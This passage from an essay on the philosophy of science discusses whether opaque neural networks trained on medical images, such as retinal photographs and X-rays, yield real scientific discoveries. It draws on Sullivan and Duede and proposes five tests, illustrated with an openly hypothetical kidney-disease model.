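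- A third predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, with an AUC of 0.91 for men when it has five pictures of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although grooming and the conventions of dating photographs also influenced the network.

Since opacity is the same in all three, Sullivan concludes that it cannot explain why they differ in how much they help people understand.

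Scientists need to know what to test before they can gather the missing evidence. With skin cancer they had a candidate, the look of the mole, before anyone built a network. They had none for sex in the retina, and the model's opacity prevented them from finding one. Sullivan's position allows for this, because it requires people to know a model's general features, though not its detailed calculations. Those general features are unknown for the retinal model.

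The dispute also depends on what counts as understanding. A network that predicts sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.97 shows that the photographs contain information about sex, but it doesn't explain why male and female retinas differ. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that stronger outside evidence and more transparency are needed when mistakes would be more harmful. By that standard, a claim that X-rays reveal an inborn difference between races needs more support than a claim that they reveal a stiff aorta.

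### Opaque models as a source of hypotheses

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) distinguishes between finding an idea and justifying it. Scientists may get a hypothesis from anywhere, including a dream or an opaque network, as long as they then test it by other means. If the test doesn't rely on the network, the network's opacity cannot weaken the conclusion.

One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then calculated which measurements affected its predictions most, and three stood out. Mathematicians used these to form a conjecture and eventually proved a theorem, and the proof doesn't depend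 on the network.

Medical images make both stages harder. The knot network received a short list of named measurements, so the researchers could directly identify the important ones. A network for X-rays receives pixels, and people have to interpret a heatmap or an altered image before they can form a hypothesis. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) raises a related problem for models that find patterns without labels. Researchers may need assumptions about the subject they hope to learn about in order to translate the output into scientific concepts. Lang and colleagues' panel could easily recognise ribs and collarbones, but might not have been able to interpret an unfamiliar feature.

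A medical check is also weaker than a proof. When researchers measure the suspected feature in more photographs from the same camera, a confound that affected the network can affect the measurement too, so an independent test needs a different instrument as well as different patients.

Duede holds that success on past data usually falls short of the standard for scientific claims, while Durán and Jongsma hold that a record of reliability can justify belief. Both can be right if they are talking about different claims. Good evidence that a model is reliable can justify a doctor in believing that a patient has kidney disease, but it cannot show that kidney disease alters the retina, because a model that detected images from the kidney clinic's camera could be just as reliable in that hospital.

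### Five tests for new biology

Researchers could reasonably call a prediction new biology if it passes these tests. The tests that require the fewest resources come first, and each rules out an explanation that would make the later tests hard to interpret.

1. The prediction holds at new sites and on new equipment, including places with different routines.
2. It survives when researchers compare only images that staff took in the same way, of patients who are alike in age and known illnesses.
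3. The same kind of network, trained on the same images, fails to predict something that the anatomy should not reveal.
4. Researchers can name a feature, measure it and show that the prediction depends on it.
5. Another instrument finds the same feature in new patients.

A hypothetical network predicts chronic kidney disease from fundus photographs of people with diabetes, with an AUC of 0.86 at the hospital that trained it. The hospital's kidney clinic meets on Tuesdays and has its own camera. All the figures in the table are invented.

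| Test | Result | Result that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New sites and equipment | AUC of 0.82 at three hospitals, one of which photographs every diabetic patient yearly | 0.55 at all three: the network probably recognised the clinic |
| Matched images and patients | 0.74 | 0.52: it read the equipment, the patient's age or a known illness |
| Impossible target | 0.51 for whether staff took the picture on a Tuesday | 0.90: a trace of the clinic remains in the matched images |
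| Measurable feature | Kidney patients have fewer small vessels near the fovea, by 0.6 standard deviations | No feature found: the signal is probably anatomical but remains unexplained |
| New patients, other instrument | Fewer vessels again, by 0.4 standard deviations | No difference: the photographs or the measuring software created the feature |

The network could do poorly at new hospitals because their cameras differ, or because their patients may have eye diseases that were absent from its training images. Researchers could separate the two causes by photographing the same people with the old camera and a new one.

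Researchers should match images by how they were taken before they match patients. If the AUC collapses when all the images come from the same camera, the signal came from how the images were taken. If it collapses only after they match patients for age and years of diabetes, the signal is anatomical but not new. They can also match on too many factors. For example, failing kidneys raise blood pressure, so comparing only people with equal blood pressure may remove part of a real effect.

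The Tuesday test shows how much a leftover trace could matter. If staff photographed 60% of the kidney patients and 20% of the others on Tuesdays, a network that perfectly identified the Tuesday images could predict kidney disease from that alone with an AUC of ½ + (0.6 − 0.2)/2, or 0.70, nearly as high as the 0.74. The failure to predict Tuesdays from the images is encouraging, but they may contain another trace that nobody tested for.

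The difference in small vessels would account for only part of the prediction. An AUC of 0.74 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.83, and the vessels account for 0.6², or 0.36, of that. If the network uses the vessels and its other clues are independent of them, its AUC should fall to about 0.69 among people with equal numbers of vessels. If it stays at 0.74, the network isn't using the vessels, though the difference in them may still be a real discovery.

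For the last test, the researchers could use OCT angiography, which maps small vessels by detecting the movement of blood and does not depend on software that traces vessels in a colour photograph. They should fix the measurement and its expected direction in advance, as Delavari and colleagues did for sex. With one eye from each of 200 people per group, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations gives a test statistic of 4.0, which chance alone would very rarely produce.

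Even then, nobody would know whether kidney disease damages the retinal vessels or diabetes damages the retina and the kidneys separately. To find out, researchers would have to scan people before their kidneys began to fail and then follow them.

A hospital can use the network without an explanation of the vessels, but it needs evidence that using it helps patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 diabetic patients have kidney disease. With an AUC of 0.82 and a cut-off halfway between the two groups' average scores, the network would find about 74 of the 100 and raise about 233 false alarms. A blood test measures kidney function more directly, so the network would be useful mainly for people who have their eyes photographed but miss their blood tests. A trial could show whether flagging them leads to earlier treatment and fewer kidney failures. The network could succeed in that trial even if nobody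 ever explained its signal, but passing all five tests would not guarantee success.
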